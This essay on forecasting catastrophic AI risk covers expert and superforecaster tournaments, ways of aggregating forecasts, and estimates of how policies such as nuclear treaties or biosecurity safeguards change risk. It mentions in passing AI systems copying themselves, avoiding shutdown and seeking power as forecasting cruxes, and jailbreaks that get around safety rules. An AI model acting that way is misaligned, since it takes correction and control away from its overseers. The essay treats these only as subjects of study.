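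The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the four outcomes favour the experts' view of AI progress, but by much less than the roughly 65 to one that would apply if they were independent, because general improvement in language models contributed to all four. The evidence still suggests that the superforecasters were too slow to expect capable AI.

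Climate experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts in both AI and climate expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but this made them more accurate only on AI.

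FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would indicate whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This doesn't show that skill is irrelevant, because accuracy on thirty-eight questions also depends a lot on luck, which would hide a modest correlation. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend, though neither algorithm is much use for estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

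More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### Twenty-two people look for the source of the gap

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a more intensive debate with fewer people. It recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts recommended by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups does not show how much forecasters in general disagree.

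Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe included the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not the reason they changed their estimates.

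In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested four explanations for the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups. One was that participants had not engaged with the other side. The hours they spent and the quality of their summaries of each other's arguments are evidence against this. However, a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

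Another possible explanation, that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, accounted for little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, FRI expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

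The number is so small partly because the gap is measured in percentage points. A sceptic who reacted to alarming news by multiplying their estimate by five would go from 0.12% to 0.6%, which closes a gap of 20 points by less than half a point. Expected changes of mind are also small because forecasters who think the answer to a question would probably raise their estimate a lot should already raise it somewhat. FRI similarly notes that if one question could be expected to remove most of the disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

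The groups also differed on which questions would most change their minds. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know about alignment, or whether developers can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. Sceptics would look for lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, would not have changed either group's views much. Both groups considered it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds.

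Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought AI would very probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the median probabilities of catastrophe were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Much of the disagreement about this century is therefore about when things might go wrong, as well as how bad they would be.

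FRI traced the rest of the disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader suggested that this willingness might come from their position more than their temperament, because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. The superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks the most, which weakens that reply a little.

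### Estimates from 2026

The most recent large set of human forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys repeatedly. The panel began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

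In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave 0.35%, 5% and 12% for a very similar event. The later numbers for 2050 and 2100 are lower, but FRI recruited a different and much larger group of experts, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Panel members also made forecasts for two scenarios described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

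| Median expert, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| All scenarios | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

One person's forecast can thus vary fivefold with their assumptions about the next few years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts on the panel's earlier questions came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of those questions concerned AI's progress and its effects on society. Even if every expert adopted the same central forecast, much of the uncertainty would remain.

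Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can look very inconsistent only because they define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, set the threshold at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of reaching it between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. LEAP's threshold is much higher, at over 800 million deaths, so its 0.3% estimate for roughly the same period need not conflict with theirs.

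At an even lower threshold, the usual order of the groups reverses. FRI asked the LEAP panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters are therefore not simply less worried about AI. In the XPT, they most doubted that a disaster could kill almost everyone.

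### Mean, median and geometric mean

A group's forecast also depends on whether it is summarised by the median or the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their mean was 16.2%, more than three times their median of 5%. The forecast depends on who is asked, too. The audience at the public event, held at Harvard University, had a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before the discussion began.

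The geometric mean of odds is a third common summary. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. To combine n forecasts, one multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

group odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose five forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%. The table shows the three summaries, and how each one changes if one forecaster gives a more extreme answer.

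| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.7% | 0.4% | 0.55% |
| Highest forecaster says 60% instead of 30% | 12.7% | 0.4% | 0.71% |
| Lowest forecaster says one in a billion instead of 0.01% | 6.7% | 0.4% | 0.056% |

The highest answer supplies about nine tenths of the mean here. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of 0% would make it zero. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which is useful when some of them are careless but a drawback when they contain real information.

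Each summary suits a different view of the disagreement. If you think one of the five is right but have no idea which, your own probability should be the mean. A government that used the median would then be ignoring the one-in-five chance that the risk is 30%. The geometric mean of odds responds consistently to new evidence. If a discovery makes everyone double their odds, the group's odds also double, whereas the mean and the odds calculated from it would not necessarily double. But one sceptic who gives an extremely small probability can outweigh several people who have thought hard about the number.

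The choice of how to combine forecasts matters less when forecasters are closer together. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) took the geometric mean of its members' probabilities of a third world war, which were 10%, 10%, 40% and 12%, and got 15%. The ordinary mean would have been 18% and the median 11%. Even so, the seven-point gap between the mean and the median is several times larger than the policy effect at issue.

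Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that averaging experts' single best guesses can be unreliable, whatever averaging method is used. In data from real expert panels, the errors were "fat-tailed", meaning that a few were enormous. Simulations with such errors showed that the average may never settle as more experts are added, because new extreme answers keep shifting it. Cooke recommends asking each expert to assign probabilities across the full range of possible answers, then combining those.

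This warning applies most directly to quantities without an upper limit, such as deaths or costs. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so no single answer can move the mean of a large group very far. Cooke recommends asking for a full forecast, and for a yes-or-no event, a single probability is one. The mean of a small group is still unstable. If one of the XPT's 29 AI experts had said 90% instead of 3%, the group's mean would have risen by three percentage points. The geometric mean of odds has a problem closer to the one Cooke describes, because there is no limit to how small people's odds can be.

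### Whether disagreement about levels carries over to differences

Forecasters who disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe could still agree about how much a policy reduces it. If each forecaster's estimates are always too high or too low by a fixed number of percentage points, they can agree on how many points the policy takes off. They can instead agree on the percentage reduction, but not the number of points, if each one's estimates are off by a fixed factor. The XPT forecasts can't all differ by a fixed number of points, because a forecaster who starts at 0.38% can't agree with someone who expects a policy to lower the risk by a whole point.

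Forecasters who disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe could still agree on what fraction of it a safety rule would remove. Suppose a catastrophe requires AI that is capable of killing everyone and has goals that lead it to do so, and a rule makes such goals a fifth less likely. Two people who disagree only about the capability would both conclude that the rule removes a fifth of the risk. If they started from the two medians in the adversarial collaboration, one person's estimate would fall from 20% to 16% and the other's from 0.12% to 0.096%. In percentage points, the first reduction is about 167 times as large as the second.

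The collaboration gives some reason to doubt that real disagreements are so simple. The groups differed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone and how well society would respond. A sceptic who expects governments to react to the first serious accidents may think a treaty would add little to what governments would do anyway. Another who thinks most of the danger is centuries away may doubt that any rule written now will still matter by then. Either could expect a smaller reduction in risk than a concerned expert would, in relative as well as absolute terms.

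Summarising forecasts can create or hide agreement about a policy's effect. If all five forecasters in the table above think that a policy removes a tenth of the risk, the group's mean falls by 0.67 percentage points and its median by 0.04. The median can also stay the same when most forecasters expect a policy to help. Suppose three people put the baseline risk at 0.4%, 3% and 30%, and the risk with the policy at 0.1%, 3% and 20%. The median is 3% both times. It is safer to calculate each person's difference or ratio before summarising. FRI did this when it worked out how much of the total catastrophic risk each LEAP respondent attributed to AI. The median share among experts was about 67% under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress.

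People who disagree about the level of risk sometimes agree about priorities. In surveys before and after the XPT, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. When FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first in their final answers. Hadshar suggests they thought AI risk was underfunded at the margin, even though it deserved less total funding than nuclear risk.

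AI researchers now seem to agree more about the direction of policy than about the size of the risk. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 30% could both give that answer without agreeing on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk.

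## Forecasting the effect of a policy instead of the level of risk

Someone who is far too pessimistic about AI will probably overestimate the risk both with a treaty and without one. Subtracting one forecast from the other removes whatever error they share. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still gives the right weight for a suitcase if you weigh yourself with and without it and subtract. We can therefore know a policy's effect better than we know either risk.

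### How much of the error cancels

Call the forecast without the policy A and the forecast with it B. Suppose the errors in both have the same spread, a standard deviation of s percentage points. The correlation between them, r, is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. The variance of the difference, which is the square of its spread, is then

Var(A − B) = s² + s² − 2rs²

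If s is 5 points and r is 0.98, this comes to 25 + 25 − 49 = 1, so the difference has a spread of one percentage point. That is a fifth of the spread of either forecast, but still as large as a one-point policy effect. If the errors follow a normal curve, a forecaster this precise would get the direction of such an effect wrong about one time in six.

| Correlation between the two errors | Spread of the difference, if each forecast has a spread of 5 points |
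|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 points |
| 0.5 | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 2.2 points |
| 0.98 | 1 point |
| 0.995 | 0.5 points |
| 0.9998 | 0.1 points |

If the correlation is below 0.5, the difference is less certain than either forecast. For a policy that lowers a risk from 10% to 9.9%, the correlation has to reach 0.9998 for the typical error in the difference to be as small as the effect.

Mistakes about when dangerous AI will arrive, or how hard it is to kill everyone, affect both forecasts and largely cancel in the difference between them. A mistake about whether governments will obey the treaty affects only B, so it doesn't cancel. The correlation between the errors in the two forecasts will be very high only for forecasters who understand what the policy does much better than they understand the danger. Nobody can measure that correlation for AI catastrophe, because that would take many outcomes.

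If forecasts of the risk with and without a policy are both wrong by the same factor, the error cancels in the relative reduction but not in the percentage-point reduction. A forecaster who overestimates both risks threefold will also overestimate the percentage-point reduction threefold.

### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people are to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 in 2028. To see how the forecasts would change, they asked the question first with no special assumption and then for various levels of ability in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

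| Assumption | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI developers keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material must also screen their customers and orders.

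The two medians for the influenza scenario imply that the safeguards cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That is only 0.85 percentage points, but it is about two thirds of the risk, which is a large effect by ordinary standards. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, calls 0.3% its baseline, but the effect of the safeguards should be measured from 1.25%. Someone who compared 0.4% with 0.3% would wrongly conclude that the safeguards make epidemics more likely.

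One of the conditions was met in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists in a test. Most experts had not expected this until after 2030. By their own conditional forecasts, they should then have raised their estimates towards 1.5%. Later that year, FRI put a similar question to 77 forecasters, and their median was again 0.3%, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. FRI defined the event slightly more broadly this time, which should have raised the figure if anything. The sample was different, so this does not prove that anyone failed to follow their own forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that forecasters will update as their conditional forecasts imply.

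The 77 forecasters also disagreed widely about the level of risk, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A single forecaster can be nearly as unsure. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a very small group causes an epidemic, and asked six experts and five superforecasters for their own estimates. The scenario with stronger AI assumes that the AI can coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack.

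| Yearly risk, with 90% range | Current AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The ranges for current and stronger AI overlap, but Righetti could still be confident that stronger AI raises the risk, because much of the uncertainty is common to both columns. In Righetti's model, for instance, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic is about 20%, but it could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. If it is 40%, both risks double and their ratio stays the same. Righetti and the reviewers also nearly agree on that ratio, which is between six and seven in both rows.

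### Six policies to prevent nuclear war

The largest set of forecasts about policy effects concerns nuclear weapons. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. In a second survey, nearly all of them estimated how six policies would change that risk. The table gives median reductions, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

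| Policy | Experts, relative reduction | Experts, percentage points | Superforecasters, relative reduction | Superforecasters, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% (10–51%) | 0.85 (0.02–4.4) | 15% (5–29%) | 0.1 (0.02–0.65) |
| Reviews by each state of how its weapons could go off by mistake | 20% (6–39%) | 0.5 (0–2) | 10% (2–25%) | 0.1 (0.01–0.4) |
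| Limits on risky AI in nuclear command systems | 20% (4–40%) | 0.5 (0–3) | 7% (2–17%) | 0.04 (0.004–0.2) |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban | 10% (0–33%) | 0.05 (0–3) | 5% (0–20%) | 0.01 (0–0.25) |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% (0–25%) | 0.1 (0–1) | 3% (0–17%) | 0.02 (0–0.13) |
| Treaty against making new bomb material | 9% (0–22%) | 0.01 (0–2) | 3% (0–11%) | 0.01 (0–0.1) |
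| All six | 50% (31–80%) | 2 (0.18–5) | 42% (24–75%) | 0.3 (0.09–1.5) |

Experts and superforecasters nearly agree that the six policies together would remove about half of the risk. In percentage points, however, the experts' median reduction is almost seven times the superforecasters', mostly because the experts start from a higher baseline. The experts also disagree with each other much more in percentage points than in relative terms. For the crisis network, the top of their middle range is about five times the bottom as a relative reduction, but 220 times the bottom in percentage points. The wide disagreement about the level of AI risk therefore carries over almost fully into estimates of absolute policy effects. Estimates of relative reductions vary less, although the two groups' medians still differ by a factor of two or three for the weaker policies.

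The forecast effect of the treaty against making new bomb material depends heavily on the unit. The experts' median is a 9% relative reduction in risk, but in percentage points it is a reduction of only 0.01, whereas a 9% reduction from a 5% baseline would be 0.45 points. The median in percentage points is so low because 42% of the experts expected the treaty to have no effect and some of the others started from a tiny baseline. Advocates and opponents of the treaty could therefore accurately cite very different effects.

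Both groups ranked the policies in much the same order, with the crisis network first. They agreed far more about which policies would help most than about how many points any of them would cut from the risk. Williams and colleagues found that experts with longer careers in the field expected the policies to help less. Participants' skill at predicting each other's forecasts did not correlate significantly with how well they thought the policies would work.

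The forecasts for all six policies together can be checked against the forecasts for each policy. If the policies worked independently, the experts' median forecasts for each policy would combine to a reduction of about 65%, but the experts forecast 50% for all six together. That makes sense if some policies would prevent the same wars. The superforecasters' medians combine to about 36% in the same way, but the superforecasters forecast 42%, which requires the policies to reinforce one another. Multiplying medians is a rough method, so the second discrepancy may mean nothing.

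A funder can only raise the chance that governments adopt a policy, so the effect of funding is smaller still than the effect of the policy. The median expert thought that $500 million for a nonprofit campaign would raise the chance of a crisis network from 15% to 25%. Multiplying that 10-point increase by the policy's effect of 0.85 percentage points gives a risk reduction of 0.085 points, or 8.5 basis points. The superforecasters' medians give a reduction of less than one basis point. Williams and colleagues warn against using their figures to judge value for money, because unlikely wars that kill far more than 10 million people probably account for much of the expected benefit.

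### A small workshop on AI policy

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made an early attempt to forecast the effects of AI policies at a two-day workshop in 2023. The organisers described four possible versions of the year 2030 and asked experts which developments would lead to each. Teams of experts and professional forecasters then forecast how government policies and agreements between AI companies would affect those developments. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that they were most optimistic about export controls on AI models and about limiting what outside software can ask a model to do so that nobody can use it to make AI improve itself.

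About 20 people took part, and each question drew an average of only five or six forecasts. Metaculus describes the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience, so the participants might well have changed them after more thought. Many of the questions were also about intermediate steps. For policies on computer hardware, for example, the group forecast whether more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, and its medians were 51% and 68% depending on the policy. A gap of 17 points is easy to see, but turning it into a change in extinction risk requires another forecast of how much the number of organisations affects that risk.

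### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a diagram of such intermediate steps, each of which may or may not happen, with a forecast of the final outcome at the end of each branch. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three strong generalist forecasters, asking each for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would greatly change their probability of human extinction by AI before 2100. From the interviews they wrote 75 precise forecasting questions.

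They ranked questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn about extinction from the answer. Let p be the forecaster's current probability of extinction, c the chance that the answer is yes, q₁ the probability of extinction after a yes and q₀ the probability after a no. Then

value of information = c × D(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, p)

where D(q, p) is the log-score penalty for continuing to say p when the right probability has become q.

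Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10% and sees a 20% chance of a warning sign that would raise it to 30%. If the sign does not appear, the probability must fall to 5%, because the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must be 10%. The value of information from learning whether the sign appears is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044. Learning whether extinction will happen would have a value of 0.325, so learning whether the sign appears would remove about 14% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average.

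Eight forecasters with strong records, all sceptical that AI will cause extinction, then rated some of the questions in this way, along with popular AI questions from Metaculus and another forecasting site, Manifold. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

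The comparison is somewhat biased towards the interview questions. The same eight people had already made quick forecasts on all 75, and McCaslin and colleagues used these forecasts to choose most of the questions for the final round. They chose the popular questions mainly by how many people had answered them. With only eight raters, one person can also dominate an average. The highest-ranked question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life. Much of its score came from one rater's strong opinion, and for every question, at least one rater learned little or nothing. The result suggests that interviews followed by screening can produce better questions than choosing by popularity, but the factor of nine is very uncertain.

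The method is also poorly suited to finding policies with small effects. If a treaty has an even chance of passing and would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, learning whether it passes removes about 0.05% of the uncertainty about extinction. A popular question about limits on computing power scored 0.13% with the eight raters, nearly three times as much. But a cut of one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. Value of information measures how much an event's outcome reduces uncertainty, which can be very little even when the event matters a great deal.

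### Where somebody later measured the effect

Nobody can check these forecasts about catastrophes, but economists and psychologists have tested whether people can predict the effects of smaller interventions. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) compared forecasts with the outcomes of 15 ways to motivate people at a simple task, some with money and some without. The average forecast of the 208 academic experts came close to the measured results and beat 96% of individual forecasts. Experts predicted the size of the results better than non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the 15 treatments. Experts with higher academic rank or more citations were no more accurate. The working-paper version reports that DellaVigna and Pope could identify a group of non-expert "superforecasters" who outperformed the experts on new predictions.

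A test with more interventions gave a less encouraging result, because independent judges failed to predict which ones would be most effective. The test was a 2021 megastudy led by Katherine Milkman. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time, on one sample and with one measure of success. In this one, 30 scientists designed 54 programmes to get members of a fitness chain to exercise more, and tried them on 61,293 people. Small rewards for returning after a missed workout worked best and raised weekly visits by up to 27%, according to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*.

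One plausible reason for the contrast is that the 54 programmes resembled each other more than DellaVigna and Pope's 15 treatments did. Predicting that paying people works better than not paying them is easier than predicting which of two sets of text messages works better. Forecasters may similarly be able to distinguish the effect of a binding AI treaty from that of a voluntary pledge, but not the effects of two versions of the treaty.

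The test most relevant to AI risk concerned laboratory skills. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI for biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

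| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists greatly overestimated the novices, with medians about 23 points too high for the internet group and 35 for the LLM group. Much of this error cancelled when one forecast was subtracted from the other, as the variance formula suggests, so their forecast of the difference was off by only about 11 points. The superforecasters were almost right about the internet group, so they had little shared error to cancel, and nearly all of their error about the LLM group remained in the difference. Both the virologists and the superforecasters predicted a benefit from LLMs that the trial did not find.

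The trial was not very precise. Its percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, which is compatible with any effect from a nine-point harm to a six-point benefit. The full sample's forecast is well outside that range, and the superforecasters' forecast is just outside it.

Even forecasters who rank policies well are likely to overestimate the effect of the policy they rank highest. If ten policies would each cut the risk by exactly one percentage point, and the forecasts of their effects have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest forecast will average about 2.5 points. Choosing that policy does no harm, because the others are equally good, but its stated benefit is about 2.5 times the true one. The same overestimate occurs when advocates look through many proposals and publicise the one with the largest forecast benefit.

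### When the condition is also news

A conditional forecast can be perfectly accurate and still give the wrong estimate of a policy's effect. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% risk of AI catastrophe, or calm, with a 4% risk. A treaty would cut the risk by a tenth in either case. Governments don't know the exact risk, but they see enough warning signs to adopt the treaty 80% of the time in the dangerous world and 20% in the calm one.

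| | Risk |
|---|---|
| Given that governments adopt the treaty | 15.1% |
| Given that they do not | 7.2% |
| Average, if nobody could adopt the treaty | 12% |
| Average, if everybody had to adopt it | 10.8% |

The treaty lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, but a forecaster who answers both conditional questions correctly will make it look as if the treaty raises the risk by about eight points. Governments mostly adopt the treaty when they are already in danger, so its adoption is evidence that the risk is higher.

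The bias can also make a policy look better than it is. If Russia and the United States sign an arms control agreement, they will have fewer weapons to use, but the signing also suggests that they are getting along better. Only the smaller arsenals are an effect of the agreement. Similarly, the LEAP experts forecast a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress and a 2% chance under slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both optimists and pessimists gave a causal reason, which is that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. But progress may also be slow because the technology has reached its limits, and a law that slowed development would not create those limits. The eight-point gap may therefore overstate how much such a law could reduce the risk.

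By design, a link in a conditional tree can reflect both what an event reveals about the risk and how the event changes it, because McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links to be causal. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that study, Aldred was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot" from AI as without one. Such an incident suggests that AI is dangerous, but it might also reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. This distinction matters for deciding how to respond to warning signs, though not for using the tree to look for them.

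Careful wording helps with this. Williams and colleagues told participants in the nuclear survey to count only what a policy causes and to ignore what its adoption would reveal, using the arms control agreement as an example. They also asked participants to assume that work on each policy would begin immediately, which makes them less likely to imagine a crisis that leads to it. It is hard to know how well people follow such instructions, but their written explanations give some indication. Someone who mentions friendlier relations, for example, has probably counted what adoption would reveal.

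A stricter version of the question has forecasters imagine that a lottery decides whether the policy goes ahead. Because the result reveals nothing about the state of the world, any difference between their forecasts with and without the policy has to come from the policy. Organisations can also run real lotteries. An agency that makes hundreds of minor decisions could collect conditional forecasts on all of them, then decide one in twenty at random and score forecasters on those. Active Site's trial could test forecasts of an effect because it assigned LLM access at random. No government will draw lots over a treaty on advanced AI, and a single draw would show almost nothing, so forecasters would have to build a track record on smaller decisions.

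### Pressure to report an effect

People who agree to assess a policy may feel that "no effect" is a lazy or unhelpful answer. If everyone lowers their forecast of the risk under the policy by a fraction of a percentage point to be polite, a useless policy will appear to have a small benefit. Claimed effects of one percentage point or less are the easiest to produce this way.

The nuclear survey gives some evidence against this worry. Depending on the policy, between 11% and 42% of the experts said it would make no difference. For the policy of ending the US president's sole authority to launch, 8% thought it would increase the risk, by slowing the country's response in a crisis or weakening deterrence. Participants were clearly willing to say that a policy wouldn't help, but those who reported a benefit may still have had a smaller bias. Researchers could measure that bias by including a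 policy that cannot plausibly matter, such as a new logo for the crisis network, and asking how much it would reduce the risk.

Researchers could also put the two versions of the question to separate groups, so that no forecaster knows which policy is being tested. This keeps people from adjusting their answers out of politeness, but it loses most of the error that cancels when one person's two answers are subtracted. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and each group has 50 people, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of one percentage point. If the same 50 people answer both versions, and their two answers have a correlation of 0.98, the standard error is 0.14 points. Separate groups would need 2,500 people each to match that, far more than the number of available experts. An AI forecasting system, however, can answer each version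 without having seen the other.

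## What AI forecasting systems add

A large language model can forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe with a treaty in one session and without the treaty in another, with no record of the first answer. Because the same model gives both answers, its errors about the danger in general still mostly cancel when a researcher compares the two forecasts. The researcher can also repeat each question hundreds of times to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

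### How much one model's answers vary

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models five times each for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%. About 54% of the variance in single answers came from differences between models and their settings, and the rest from chance variation between runs. The models' five-run averages had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, which implies a typical model's answer varied by around four points from one run to the next.

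With that much noise, detecting a gap of one percentage point between two versions of a question takes about 250 runs of each version, at the same significance level and power as in the comparison of worlds with and without a treaty. Detecting a gap of a tenth of a point takes about 25,000 runs of each. Kauk's 3,330 calls cost about $35, so the first comparison would cost roughly $5 and the second roughly $530. More runs measure one model's forecast more precisely, but they don't add the opinions of other forecasters.

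Repeated forecasts varied less in *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), which used a model to produce three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between survey responses rather than among the three forecasts for each one. This share isn't directly comparable with Kauk's 54%, because it also rises when the cases differ more from one another.

AI forecasts can be consistent between runs and still be wrong. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) audited several models' forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. A typical forecast moved by only about two percentage points between runs, but every model was too pessimistic. Their average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%, while 75% of the trials were completed, and more runs would not have corrected that error.

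Claude, Anthropic's model, had the lowest average forecast in that audit but was the best at distinguishing trials that finished from those that didn't. Given one of each, it assigned the higher probability to the one that finished about 93% of the time, though some of this may be recall of published results rather than foresight. Its forecasts were informative about differences between trials even though their average level was wrong.

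### A weekly forecast of catastrophe

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophic risk forecasts made entirely by AI. It uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, taking at most one from each family. The index combines results from many AI benchmarks. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each week every model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

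A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. These were the medians on 10 September:

| Horizon | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
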